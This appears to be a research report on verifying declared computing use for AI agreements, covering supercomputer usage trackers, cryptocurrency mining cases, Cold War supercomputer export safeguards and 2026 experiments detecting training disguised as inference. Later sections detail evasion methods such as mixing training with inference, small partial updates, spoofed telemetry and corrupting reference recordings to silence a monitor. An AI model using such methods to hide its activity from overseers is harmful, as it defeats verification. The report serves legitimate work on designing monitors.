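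Leftover module commands probably tend to inflate the counts for packages that are already common, because people are most likely to copy scripts for popular software.

Tracking records can also mix up two programs when the user has made no mistake. On Linux, a running process can replace its program with another and keep the same process ID, as when a command shell is replaced by the program it was asked to start. SIREN's timestamps are accurate only to the second, so both programs can appear under the same job number, process ID and time. Its developers added a hash of each executable's path to keep the entries separate. Without the hash, a database could list one program's libraries under another's name.

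### Trackers that users may switch off

Users of Argonne's Polaris supercomputer can unload XALT. ALCF asks them to email staff the reason if they do, but its instructions don't mention needing approval. Users can have good reasons, such as the software conflicts that Argonne staff ran into with Conda.

When a job has no XALT record, staff can't tell from that alone whether the user unloaded the tracker or XALT missed the program. Emails from users could help staff find out, but only some users may send them, and an email gives only the user's own account of why the record is missing.

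Which work gets recorded also depends on the default setting. Users had to turn SIREN on for the LUMI trial, while Argonne's Autoperf ran unless they turned it off. Users who opt in or out aren't a random sample, so a center can't assume that the unrecorded work resembles the recorded work.

Privacy is another reason for centers to limit what they collect, since commands and file contents can reveal unpublished research. Jakobsche and Ciorba say one advantage of fuzzy hashes is that a center doesn't have to examine the raw contents of users' files. A verifier for an AI agreement could accept similar limits, but would have to count any computing done with the tracker off as unexplained.

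### Cryptocurrency mining on research computers

Some cryptocurrencies issue new coins through a calculation called mining, which is designed to take a great deal of computing. Someone who mines on a research computer keeps the coins and can sell them for ordinary money, while the center pays for the hardware and electricity.

Some of the people known to have mined cryptocurrency on supercomputers had legitimate access to them. The NSF Office of Inspector General (2014) reported that a researcher had mined bitcoin on NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities. In the same year, somebody at Harvard mined dogecoin, a similar currency, on the university's Odyssey cluster. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for 'Dogecoin' Mining Operation* quotes an internal email saying this was done to enter a mining contest. In early 2018, a contractor at CSIRO, Australia's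 national science agency, mined two cryptocurrencies on its supercomputers. CSIRO had hired him that January for data archiving and software support, according to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020).

Other cases involved intruders. At least a dozen European supercomputers shut down after attacks in May 2020, according to the BBC's *Europe's supercomputers hijacked by attackers for crypto mining*. CERN's *Computer Security* (2025) discusses an attack on a remote site of the grid that processes data from CERN's particle collider. w.media's *Crypto-mining attack hits Lengau supercomputer as South Africa readies upgrade* (2026) reports that in 2026 attackers installed cryptocurrency mining software on Lengau, a supercomputer at South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing.

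These accounts leave many of the basic facts out:

| Case | Computing taken | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF-funded centers, reported in 2014 | Over $152,000 | Not stated | An open connection to a site abroad |
| Harvard, 2014 | "Significant resources" | Not stated | Not stated |
| CSIRO, 2018 | A$76,668 | Just over a month | Impaired performance |
| European centers, May 2020 | Not stated | About 12 days at one British center | Warnings from other centers, at least in Britain |
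| Physics grid site, found in October 2024 | Part of the capacity of dozens of servers | Months | Not stated |
| Lengau, 2026 | Not stated | Some time in May and June | Not stated |

Mining cost the public far more than it earned the miners. The NSF researcher's coins were worth between $8,000 and $10,000 when the inspector general first reported the case, so the computing cost at least 15 times as much as he stood to gain. The contractor in Australia made A$9,422, about an eighth of the cost to CSIRO reported in iTnews' *CSIRO IT contractor spared jail for mining Monero on supercomputer*.

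Cleaning up after an intrusion can use even more resources. The physics site was offline for four months after it detected the attack, and a team of five spent that time responding. CERN estimates the total loss at 30 to 40 months of staff time and 10% of the site's investment in computing.

The penalties varied widely. Harvard permanently barred its miner from all its research computing facilities. An Australian court sentenced the contractor to 15 months, to be served in the community, with 300 hours of community service. His offence carried a maximum of ten years in prison.

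The NSF researcher was not prosecuted. Investigators found too little evidence of criminal intent, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *OIG Semiannual Report September 2014* (2014). The office recommended barring him from federal funding for three years, and he eventually agreed to a voluntary exclusion and community service. The government also auctioned the bitcoin, which had risen so much in price that the sale returned more than five times the cost of the computing to the NSF. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2018) records the amount as almost $820,000.

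### What exposed the miners

None of these accounts credits a software tracker or the accounting records with exposing the mining. Accounting would not have helped in the NSF case, because the researcher used time allocated to NSF-funded projects and the entries would have shown an authorized user charging hours to a valid project.

The cases are weaker evidence about trackers, because XALT's founding paper came out in 2014, the year the NSF case became public, and the accounts of later cases don't mention whether the centers ran a tracker. The CSIRO contractor used a ready-made mining program. A tracker with a list of such programs might have caught it if he had kept its usual name.

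The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021) describes how the NSF case was discovered. One weekend, staff at one of the centers noticed unusual behavior in the researcher's account, including an open connection to a site outside the United States. They cut the connection and considered whether somebody had stolen his account. When they contacted him, he said he had started the processes as part of his research. The center later determined that the processes were mining bitcoin.

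His answer is the closest these cases come to a false workload declaration. The center did not have to rely on his answer, because it owned the machine and could examine what he had run. A verifier without that access would have had only a plausible explanation from a qualified scientist. Researchers also make a kind of declaration before they start. Copos and Peisert note that applicants for time at open scientific centers are expected to list the programs they anticipate using, and that user agreements usually restrict them legally.

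The two universities reported that the researcher might have taken steps to conceal his activities, including reaching one supercomputer through a mirror site in Europe. If this was the foreign connection that the staff noticed, his attempt to hide may have given him away, but the inspector general's reports don't link the two.

The first center then alerted the other NSF centers, and one of them found that he had been mining there too. His home institution checked its own machines and found that he had mined Litecoin, another currency. According to the memorandum, neither discovered the mining until it had a reason to examine this user. Checking one suspect's activity is much easier than searching for an unknown miner among thousands of users.

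At CSIRO, the mining interfered with other people's work. The agency detected what the Australian Federal Police call a serious impairment of its infrastructure and reported it immediately. The magistrate found that the mining had reduced the performance of two supercomputers that other government and research organizations also used. Mining is exposed this way only if it takes enough capacity for someone else to notice. An AI developer training a model on its own chips would have no other users to complain.

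### The disputed attacks of May 2020

It is less clear how much mining took place in the European attacks. The attackers moved between centers using stolen credentials. The security team of EGI, a federation of European computing centers, warned that a group was targeting academic data centers for mining, but SecurityWeek reported that the warning covered two incidents that might not be connected. EGI (2020) wrote that mining software had affected the targets "in some instances".

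The University of Edinburgh, whose ARCHER supercomputer was among those shut down, denied that mining was involved. The Block quotes the university's statement in *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020) and corrected an earlier version of the article. James Davenport, who led the response at the University of Bath, writes in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026) that he and others thought mining might be camouflage for something else. Staff at the centers knew about the intrusions, but some disagreed about their purpose.

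Davenport's account also shows how much the discovery depended on people contacting each other. Jülich, a German center, told the German branch of the manufacturer Cray, and Cray's British branch warned ARCHER. Bath learned of the problem through a forwarded email late on May 11, when its own machine, Balena, had been under attack for about eight days. The next evening, its system administrator saw no sign that the attackers had gained full control. By the following afternoon he believed that Balena had been compromised, and the team took it offline. Meanwhile, Davenport discovered that the mail system was marking the team's messages about the attack as spam.

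Another British center told the Bath team that its intruder had obtained administrator rights and left behind what was probably a toolkit for altering log files. An intruder with those rights can change the records that staff would use to reconstruct the attack, and operators under an AI agreement would have the same rights from the start.

South Africa's government responded to the Lengau attack by strengthening monitoring of the system. Mzekandaba (2026), in *Cause of breach on SA's supercomputer revealed*, reports that the science minister blamed weaknesses in the aging system, parts of which the manufacturers no longer fully supported. The new measures include checks for abnormal workloads. These checks will be useful only if staff can tell abnormal work from the large amount of legitimate work that centers often can't identify.

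### Why the known cases give no rate of evasion

We know about these cases because somebody noticed the misuse and somebody made it public. The number of known cases is therefore:

known cases = all cases × share noticed × share of those made public

We can count only the cases that became public. If centers noticed half of all cases and half of those became public, six known cases would mean 24 in total. If centers noticed one in ten and published one in ten of those, the total would be 600. The six cases here are consistent with either assumption, and they probably don't include every public case.

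The NSF case is a poor basis for estimating how often institutions notice mining, because it would probably never have become public if all three institutions where the researcher mined had missed him. Apparently only one of them noticed without being told. Suppose each institution independently has a 10% chance of noticing a miner. All three would miss him about 73% of the time (0.9³), and those cases would not appear in anyone's records. In every known case, at least one of the three would have noticed, so the detection rate would look like 33% or more.

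The known cases were also probably easier to notice than most. The miner at Harvard used significant resources for a contest, and the contractor at CSIRO slowed down machines that other organizations depended on. Someone who used less computing or stopped sooner would have been less likely to be noticed. The physics site did not detect its intruders for months, even though they had taken over dozens of servers.

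Whether a case becomes public depends partly on who is responsible for reporting it. The NSF's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, which helps explain why the NSF case is so well documented. The Harvard case reached the public through an internal email, and officials declined to discuss it with The Harvard Crimson. CERN wrote about the physics site as a warning to others but withheld its name and even the local currency.

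A center could measure its detection rate by having a trusted employee run a harmless mining program at random times without telling the monitoring staff, then counting how many of these runs the staff found. The researchers on Volta also ran miners deliberately, but to test a classifier rather than a center's staff.

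## Supercomputer export controls as an earlier attempt to verify use

A center that investigates a suspected miner checks how someone uses the center's own machine. Governments have rarely tried to check how another country uses a computer, and the closest case is a set of US export controls. From the 1980s, the United States let some countries buy American supercomputers only if they agreed not to use them for nuclear weapons work. In the terms of an AI agreement, the buyer was the operator, its stated purpose for the machine was the declaration, and the US government was the verifier.

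The government cared about use because one machine could do both permitted and forbidden work. *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000) gave the US Senate a list of military applications and the speeds of the computers that ran them. Johnson worked for the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The regulations measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Weather forecasting ran on machines rated at 20,000 to 22,000 MTOPS, and simulations of nuclear blasts ran on machines rated at about 10,500 to 21,000. A computer fast enough for the weather models was therefore fast enough for most or all of the blast simulations.

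India and China both said they wanted a Cray, the leading American make of supercomputer, for weather forecasting. Time reported that President George H. W. Bush approved China's purchase five days before leaving office in 1993, over objections from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

### The Cray at India's weather center

India wanted to buy an American supercomputer to predict the monsoon. American officials worried that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, or that India would use the computer for defense work. In December 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported a tentative agreement on safeguards after a year of deadlock. The United States had wanted Americans to operate the computer and inspect it without warning. India objected that this would infringe its sovereignty. Observers widely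 believed that the United States had dropped both demands, but the negotiators kept the terms secret.

A letter from President Ronald Reagan to Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi, held by the National Security Archive (1987), confirms that the sale depended on this agreement. The two governments signed a deal in October 1987 for a smaller machine than India had requested. According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, India had asked for the two-processor Cray XMP-24 and settled for the single-processor XMP-14. The Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987) records an Indian minister telling parliament that the processors in the two models were identical. The United States had limited both how much computing India got and what India could use it for. The limit on capacity was much easier to enforce because it held whatever programs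 India ran.

The Cray went into service in March 1989 at the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting in New Delhi. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that it remained under direct US security until 1994. A recollection in Geospatial World describes a US-chosen gatekeeper who closely monitored the center's visitors and the work they ran. India's space agency needed a faster computer to process radar images, which took up to 18 hours each on its own machine, but the gatekeeper's presence effectively ruled out using the Cray.

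The gatekeeping apparently stopped some military work too. Stuart Auerbach's 1993 newspaper article, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), cites a Times of India report from the previous May. According to that report, the center had turned away aeronautical engineers who wanted to use the Cray for "urgent calculations" for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles.

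Cray officials pointed to this episode as evidence that the safeguards worked. I would not expect a gatekeeper to produce better evidence, but it is secondhand, and Cray had an interest in further sales. The engineers had also asked openly. A meteorologist with a valid account who ran a weapons calculation among the forecasts would have been much harder to stop. The NSF researcher who mined bitcoin was likewise an authorized user with a valid allocation.

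These accounts don't necessarily conflict with the reports from 1986, since a gatekeeper who watches the users is different from an American crew that runs the machine. Because the terms are secret, it is unclear who kept the usage logs in New Delhi, and whether the gatekeeper read them or relied on what users said they were doing.

### What a safeguard plan required

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses these exports, later published the US government's standard terms. Its *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* gives the version in force after April 2006. India's terms in 1987 may have been different.

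The buyer signed the plan on its own letterhead and promised, among other things, that:

- it would use the computer only for approved activities, and never for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to deliver them
- the computer would generate usage logs, which the buyer's security staff would inspect and keep for at least two years
- the security staff would inspect programs "as necessary" and remove any that broke the license conditions
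- the staff would approve every user, control passwords and monitor security around the clock
- nobody would upgrade the computer or use it remotely without US permission
- US officials could inspect the site at short notice, analyze any program, read current and archived logs, and check who the users were

On paper, the plan gave the United States access to more information than most supercomputing centers collect about their own users. An inspector could examine the program itself, whereas XALT can supply its path and hash.

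But the buyer's own staff did all the routine work, including keeping the logs, deciding which programs to inspect and judging whether they were acceptable. A buyer who intended to cheat could have edited the logs before an inspector arrived. The plan required software to protect the integrity of the accounting system, but the buyer's staff ran that software too.

The plan also called for "logs and other records of usage" without listing what each entry must include, so an ordinary accounting record of users and hours might have been enough. It required the buyer to protect archived files and backups, but didn't expressly require the buyer to keep a copy of every program it ran. An inspector who found a suspicious entry from a year earlier might therefore have been unable to examine the program itself.

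### Who read the logs

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) lists safeguards that a supercomputer export license could include, such as log inspections, short-notice visits and remote electronic monitoring. Commerce Department officials told GAO that they might have reviewed logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered the safeguard plans ultimately the exporter's responsibility.

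This gave the job to companies that hoped to sell the same customers their next computer. In 1997, IBM twice upgraded a supercomputer at an Indian institute, from 1.4 billion operations per second to 3.2 billion and then 5.8 billion. The Wisconsin Project's *Made in America?* reports that Commerce had licensed the original installation but not the upgrades, and that the US Customs Service opened an investigation. The Wisconsin Project was not neutral, since it campaigned against such exports. If its account is right, IBM committed the violation and was also the company best placed to report it.

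None of the GAO audits describes a violation case that began with a log, and none gives the number of logs that anyone read or the number found to be clean. The absence of known cases is therefore very weak evidence against log review, since few or none of the logs may have been read.

### Visits after delivery

In January 1996, the Clinton administration stopped requiring licenses for most computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS sold to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Exporters had to decide for themselves whether a buyer was civilian. Seventeen computers then went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. GAO reports that an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 to 17 counts of violating export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

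Congress responded with a law that made exporters notify Commerce before such sales. It also required Commerce to conduct post-shipment verifications, which were visits to every computer above 2,000 MTOPS exported on or after November 18, 1997, to any of about 50 countries of concern. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), officials had to record the computer's serial number and location, ask who had remote access, and look for upgrades and signs of military involvement. They also had to consider whether security at the site seemed too strict for a commercial facility.

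The auditors reported these results for computers exported in the first year:

| Destination | Computers exported | Visits completed | Share visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| 15 other countries | 55 | 20 | 36% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

Outside China, Commerce had visited about half the computers. The total was low partly because many of the remaining visits were still only planned or were awaiting action at an embassy.

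China refused all visits until June 1998, citing sovereignty, and 105 of its unvisited computers had arrived before then. Another 82 arrived later but lacked the Chinese end-user certificate that the new arrangement between the two governments required for a visit. The United States did not make exporters obtain these certificates until early 1999, so it was partly responsible for over 40% of the unvisited computers in China.

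Even with a certificate, the United States had little control over a visit. According to Johnson, China treated American requests as non-binding, and one of its own ministries would carry out any check. US staff could attend only if invited. China would allow no check more than six months after a computer arrived, so a buyer could wait that long before starting forbidden work.

Some allies restricted access as well. Britain, Germany and France did not let US officials make these visits, but they did the checks themselves and sent Washington the results.

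Commerce told Congress that all 104 completed visits were favorable, meaning that officials had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of its export. This was partly a result of how Commerce classified the visits. Another visit had revealed that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user, but Commerce counted that visit as incomplete because it was still investigating.

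### Where a computer stood and what it ran

As the two diverted computers illustrate, a visiting official can see that a machine is missing or that a military organization owns it. Officials of the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that it was easy to conceal a computer's use, and that the visiting officials had no computer-specific training. GAO concluded that visits, as traditionally conducted, confirmed only that the machine was there. Experts could find out more by analyzing the data on the machine, but this would be costly and intrusive.

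Some of the people who made the visits were more confident. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) surveyed the Commerce agents who checked exports of all kinds of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). About two-thirds of the 26 who replied said it was easy to assess compliance with license conditions for digital computers. They may have been thinking of conditions such as a ban on connecting the machine to a wide-area network, which is much easier to check than what a program calculates. I would give more weight to the laboratory officials on concealed use, because their own institutions used such computers for weapons work.

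The 2004 audit also found that Commerce had checked only 428 of the 7,680 licenses it approved for countries of concern in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. In 62 of the checks it rated favorable, nobody had seen the item. The auditors contacted 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia, and nine said that US officials had never raised the license conditions. Only five had a copy of them.

Better preparation could help. Before one visit in 2003, Commerce had a team of engineers spend a day learning about the semiconductor manufacturing tools that a Chinese company had imported. The engineers then examined the equipment and determined that the company had complied with its license. A general-purpose computer is harder to check because its owner can delete a program before the inspectors come and reinstall it after they leave.

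Commerce officials said that no closed enforcement case had begun with a visit. Their database did not record how cases started, so they were evidently relying on memory rather than a count. The visits may also have deterred some buyers, which would not appear in enforcement records.

In at least one case, officials recognized in advance that they could not verify use. For that reason, experts from five federal agencies voted in October 1995 against Cray's application to sell a computer to Israel's Ministry of Defense for a secret site. The government later approved the sale, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

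### Why the United States loosened the controls

The number of computer export licenses fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in fiscal year 1997, mostly because fewer sales needed one. The limit for unlicensed sales to civilian buyers in countries of concern then rose from 7,000 MTOPS to 12,300 in 1999 and 20,000 in 2000.

The official reason was that fast computers had become too common to control. The administration relied heavily on a 1995 Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, which the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. As GAO describes it, the study weighed the difficulty of tracking a type of computer against what government and industry would pay to do so. The difficulty depended on six factors:

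- the computer's power
- its physical size
- how easily the owner could upgrade it
- how many units the makers sold
- whether they sold directly or through resellers
- the price of a basic system

Thousands of small computers sold through resellers are harder to track than a few hundred large ones sold directly to known customers, especially once the small computers' first owners replace them and pass them on. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable, and that those of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997.

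They also warned that buyers could get around speed limits by adding processors to a computer or linking many small computers. India had already done the latter. After Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, the US government spent two years arguing over safeguards, and India withdrew from the deal in December 1992. Meanwhile, Indian scientists had linked as many as 256 readily available computers to build the Param, which India could use for weapons work without asking anyone. Auerbach reported that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy.

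GAO was not persuaded that control had become impossible. It found that the Stanford study offered no empirical evidence for its thresholds and did not assess how countries of concern could use the computers, although the government had requested that assessment. The study's principal author said the government had not collected enough data for one. GAO also found that American companies and their subsidiaries still dominated the world market, and that China, India and Russia built only small numbers of slower machines. US energy officials believed India's Param ran at about 2,000 MTOPS, but India had refused to let them test it.

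Later increases relied partly on forecasts. Johnson testified that the administration based the levels it announced in July 1999 on Intel processors it expected to be on the market a year later, not on actual sales. Another reason, according to BIS, was that national security agencies could find no definite speed at which computers became useful for military work.

The spread of fast computers and the failure to verify their use were largely separate problems. The United States had stopped reading the logs, and its visits showed little beyond a machine's location, so it would not have known what buyers ran even if supercomputers had remained rare. Reading every log perfectly would not have stopped a buyer from doing the forbidden work on a cluster of uncontrolled machines in another building. Officials justified loosening the controls by citing the availability of fast computers, so the loosening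 is not evidence that monitoring had been tried properly and failed.

The spread of fast computers made verification harder, since each cheap new machine above the threshold required another visit. Commerce complained in 1999 that it would soon be unable to make all the visits, although GAO noted that Commerce had no analysis to support this. When the government proposed raising the limits again, GAO objected in one of its 2002 *Export Controls* reports that the United States already could not monitor the use of many of the computers it exported.

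## Experiments with operators who hide AI training

US officials never measured how often they would notice forbidden work on an exported supercomputer. In three studies from 2026, researchers measured something similar for AI. They ran training on GPUs, disguised some of it as inference or other permitted work, and counted how often a detector detected it. They acted as both operator and verifier, so the results cover only the disguises they thought of.

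### Two ways to check a declaration

A verifier could build a detector by running inference, training and disguised training on its own chips, recording power use or other readings, and training a classifier to tell permitted work from prohibited work. The classifier would then have to work on the operator's chips and against disguises the verifier had not anticipated.

The alternative needs only examples of permitted work. The verifier records the operator's chips while they run the declared work, and later flags anything that looks different from the recordings. Kimpson calls this a signature check. The idea comes from Scher and Thiergart, who would give inspectors temporary access to the operator's code while they record.

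A signature check resembles XDMoD's list of known programs. Any job that isn't on the list is unmatched, so the list doesn't have to describe every possible misuse. At a scientific center, an unmatched job is a poor sign of misuse, since researchers may run any program they like. Kimpson points out that an agreement could require the operator to declare every workload. Anything unmatched would then be undeclared work or a mistake in the recordings, and the verifier would have a reason to investigate it.

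### Classifiers and unfamiliar disguises

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia GPUs already take, such as power draw, temperature and memory in use. They collected nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. The runs included training, inference, scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A random forest labeled each 30-second window as training or not, and was right 98.2% of the time.

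The paper presents this as a result without disguises, but the result covers 1,396 runs, of which only 983 were undisguised. The test must therefore have included most of the disguised runs, probably with similar runs in the training data. The classifier averaged 97.6% accuracy on undisguised workloads that it had not trained on.

The classifier also labeled about 3% of the non-training windows as training. A new window started every 15 seconds, so at that rate a GPU doing only permitted work would produce about seven false flags an hour. A verifier could require several flags in a row, or a higher confidence score, but would then miss some short or well-disguised training.

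Rahman and Tajdari next ran five rounds in which they designed disguises to exploit weaknesses in the current classifier, then retrained it with recordings of those disguises. They tried lowering the chip's activity, using less memory, imitating other programs, mixing training with inference and spreading the work over several GPUs. In the last round they used full knowledge of the classifier, as if the operator had stolen it from the verifier.

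Once the classifier had trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. To estimate how it would do against a new one, they left each of 20 families of disguise out of the training data in turn:

| Disguises left out of the training data | Average detection |
|---|---|
| 18 families designed without inside knowledge | 95.2% |
| All 20 families | 92.2% |
| Training mixed with inference, with inside knowledge | 87.4% |
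| The same, but updating only a small part of the model | 42.6% |

Operators didn't always need inside knowledge to evade detection. One of the simplest disguises, which kept the GPU lightly used, reduced detection to 59.1% when the classifier had no examples of it. The four families that spread training over several GPUs were detected at least 99.6% of the time. Training on several GPUs is closer to what an agreement would restrict, but the experiments used no more than eight GPUs in one machine.

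Rahman and Tajdari also argue on physical grounds that the verifier has the advantage. For the same amount of text, training takes about three times as much computation as inference, because calculating the corrections to a model takes twice as much work as running it. An operator can spread out the energy use from this extra computation but can't eliminate it. However, the verifier would need to know how much inference the operator did, because an operator could claim more than it performed to account for the energy used in training.

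A more basic weakness is that the readings reach the verifier through software the operator controls. The operator could replace them with old readings from real inference, so the method depends on tamper-resistant hardware. An independent meter would also help. Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's readings with those from a smart plug at the wall on one desktop computer. Some disguises made the rest of the computer draw 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 for ordinary AI and scientific work, and the GPU's sensors could not detect the difference.

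In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 to avoid relying on the operator's software. They sampled changes in current about 10 million times a second for five seconds per recording. They made 930 recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted these recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even though it had not been trained on the models in the test.

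Unlike inference, a training step updates the model's weights. This update mostly moves data to and from memory, so the electrical current briefly drops.

They then tested four disguises: splitting up the update, slowing the chip down, mixing in inference, and making small updates to part of the model amid a lot of inference. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the one left out. It detected at least 99% of the training under each of the first three disguises, but only 48% to 88% (95% confidence interval) under the small partial updates. Rahman and Tajdari quote a similar range, 43% to 87%, but those figures are the averages for two families of disguise.

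The classifier did badly on the small updates because they took up only about 1% of each recording and barely changed measurements taken over the full five seconds. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a second test that looks for a single brief dip with the right depth and frequencies. If it finds one in a recording labeled "inference", it changes the label to "training". This raised detection to at least 98%. It also increased the false-alarm rate by 2.5 percentage points when they set the threshold on some recordings and checked it on others.

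The 98% isn't a fair estimate for a new disguise, because the researchers designed the second test for this one. An operator who knew about the test would presumably try to hide the dip. But the disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% on the four models for which the paper reports this figure. At the upper end, the operator would need more than three times as many GPU-hours for the same training.

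### Comparing current with recordings of declared work

Kimpson tested the signature check on one H200, using 23.4 hours of electrical current recordings. The test used a language model with 168 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and commercial models can have thousands of times as many. The declared activities were generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle.

Kimpson summarized each five-second window with 25 measurements and gave them to an isolation forest, a method that repeatedly splits data at random. A window unlike the declared work tends to end up alone after fewer splits, which gives it a higher score. The detector flags any window that scores above a threshold, which Kimpson set so that 5% of the windows in separate recordings of declared work exceeded it.

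The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in every group of disguised training, although it had no examples of any group. The disguises were alternating training with inference, running the two side by side, altering timing, padding, and reducing power. The detector's design did draw on some knowledge of training, because Kimpson adapted its 25 measurements from ones that Gargiulo and Kulp had chosen to separate training from inference.

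A verifier would have to watch continuously, so Kimpson also ran the detector as a monitor over a day of recordings. The monitor raised an alarm when the detector flagged three of five consecutive windows, with a new window starting every second. Kimpson had hidden 192 episodes of training in periods of text generation, lasting from about five seconds to four minutes. The recording cut four of them short. The monitor detected all of the other 188, although an alarm was already on when 47 began. For the remaining 141, the median delay was three seconds.

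The monitor raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, and it did so while the GPU was idle. The GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated text for only 28.5 minutes. The monitor raised no alarms during text generation, but that period was so short that the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6.3 an hour. A data center with 10,000 GPUs and a monitor on each could therefore have anywhere from almost no false alarms to 63,000 an hour during text generation. The test day included no prompt reading, so the false-alarm rate for that is unknown.

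An alarm also shows only that the GPU did something unlike its declared work. Undeclared non-AI programs kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. The detector even flagged a training run that discarded every update and so never changed the model. The verifier would have to investigate each alarm, and the operator might have a legitimate explanation.

For comparison, Kimpson trained a classifier on the same GPU with examples of declared work, training and the other disguises. It also detected all 188 episodes, but raised three false alarms in the 28.5 minutes of text generation and detected only 76% of one run with altered timing. The signature check did somewhat better, although it used less information.

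Two classifiers that Kimpson trained on Gargiulo and Kulp's data, following their method, were less reliable on the new recordings. The one trained on examples of disguised training labeled every window of prompt reading as training. The other did so for only 2.4% of them, but it missed an entire run in which training and inference shared the GPU. Differences in equipment may explain part of this, but Kimpson's version of the method was only 91% accurate even on Gargiulo and Kulp's own data.

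### Loud and silent failure

The signature check depends on its reference recordings, which the verifier has to make on hardware that the operator controls. There are two sets. The detector learns what declared work looks like from one, and the verifier uses the other to set the threshold. Kimpson left workloads out of one or both sets to see what would happen:

| The detector learned from | The threshold came from | Hidden training | Alarms on declared work |
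|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation, prompt reading, idle | Text generation, idle | All 188 episodes detected | One |
| Text generation | Text generation | Alarm already on at the start of 164 episodes | On for 99.97% of idle time |
| Text generation | Text generation, idle | All 188 episodes missed | None |

The second row describes a failure that inspectors would notice. They might cause it by recording only text generation and forgetting that the GPU would sometimes be idle. The constant alarms would make the monitor useless, but inspectors would know from them that the recordings needed fixing. Similarly, a supercomputing center's staff can tell that their list of known programs is incomplete when many jobs don't match anything on it.

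The last row shows a silent failure. The detector had not been trained on idle GPUs, so it gave the idle recordings high scores. These raised the threshold from 0.57 to 0.79, which was above the scores for hidden training. The monitor then missed every episode and raised no alarms, so the verifier would have had no sign of a problem. A center would have the same trouble if somebody added a pattern to its list that matched almost any file name, because coverage would appear to improve while the labels became meaningless.

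An operator could also deliberately corrupt the recordings by training during them. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows (about 28 minutes) of declared work that set the threshold. The detector then missed every window of the hidden run that most resembled inference. Because Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of windows exceeded it, training that made up 5% of the recordings was enough to raise the threshold into the range of the training scores.

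Training can also contaminate the recordings that the detector learns from. When training made up 7% of those recordings, the detector accepted ordinary training as declared work but still flagged training that updated only a small part of the model. Neither kind of contamination produced extra alarms on declared work.

The verifier therefore needs to be sure that the operator isn't training during the recordings. Kimpson compares this to verifying nuclear warheads against a template, where the difficulty is proving that the template is a real warhead. The verifier would also have to record on several days. When Kimpson used ten windows from a single session as the reference, the test flagged 29% of text generation from other days and 11% from the rest of the same session.

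### Testing a monitor with known training

A verifier can test for silent failures by deliberately running training and checking whether the monitor flags it. NERSC similarly ran daily test scripts to check whether its Python tracker was losing reports. Kimpson's monitor flagged only 0.17% of windows of undisguised training in the silent failure shown in the table, so one such test would have exposed it.

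The test doesn't work as well when an operator has corrupted the threshold. After Kimpson added the 18 windows of training, the detector still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, but it completely missed the most inference-like hidden run. A verifier who tested only with undisguised training would have concluded that the monitor worked.

To find this problem, the verifier would have to test with training disguised as inference as well as whatever the operator might be hiding. The signature check was supposed to make such examples unnecessary. Testing would still be less demanding than building a classifier, because the verifier would need only a few difficult cases instead of a representative collection.

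### From one GPU to a data center

The margin was small even though Kimpson's operator did not adapt its disguises to the detector. The threshold was 0.629, and the lowest score in the most inference-like run was 0.658. Some windows of declared work scored as high as 0.68. An operator who could measure these scores might find a disguise that stayed below the threshold.

A real operator would also declare more than three activities of one small model. It might serve many models to a constantly changing number of users, and the verifier would need recordings of all this work. Each addition could make the detector accept a wider range of behavior and leave more room for hidden training, but Kimpson did not test this.

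*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies how to detect training from a whole data center's power use when the operator knows how the detector works. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time and then exchange results, so their combined power use rises and falls about once a second. The detector looks for this rhythm and can follow it if the speed drifts. In simulations where the operator didn't disguise the training, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of power readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

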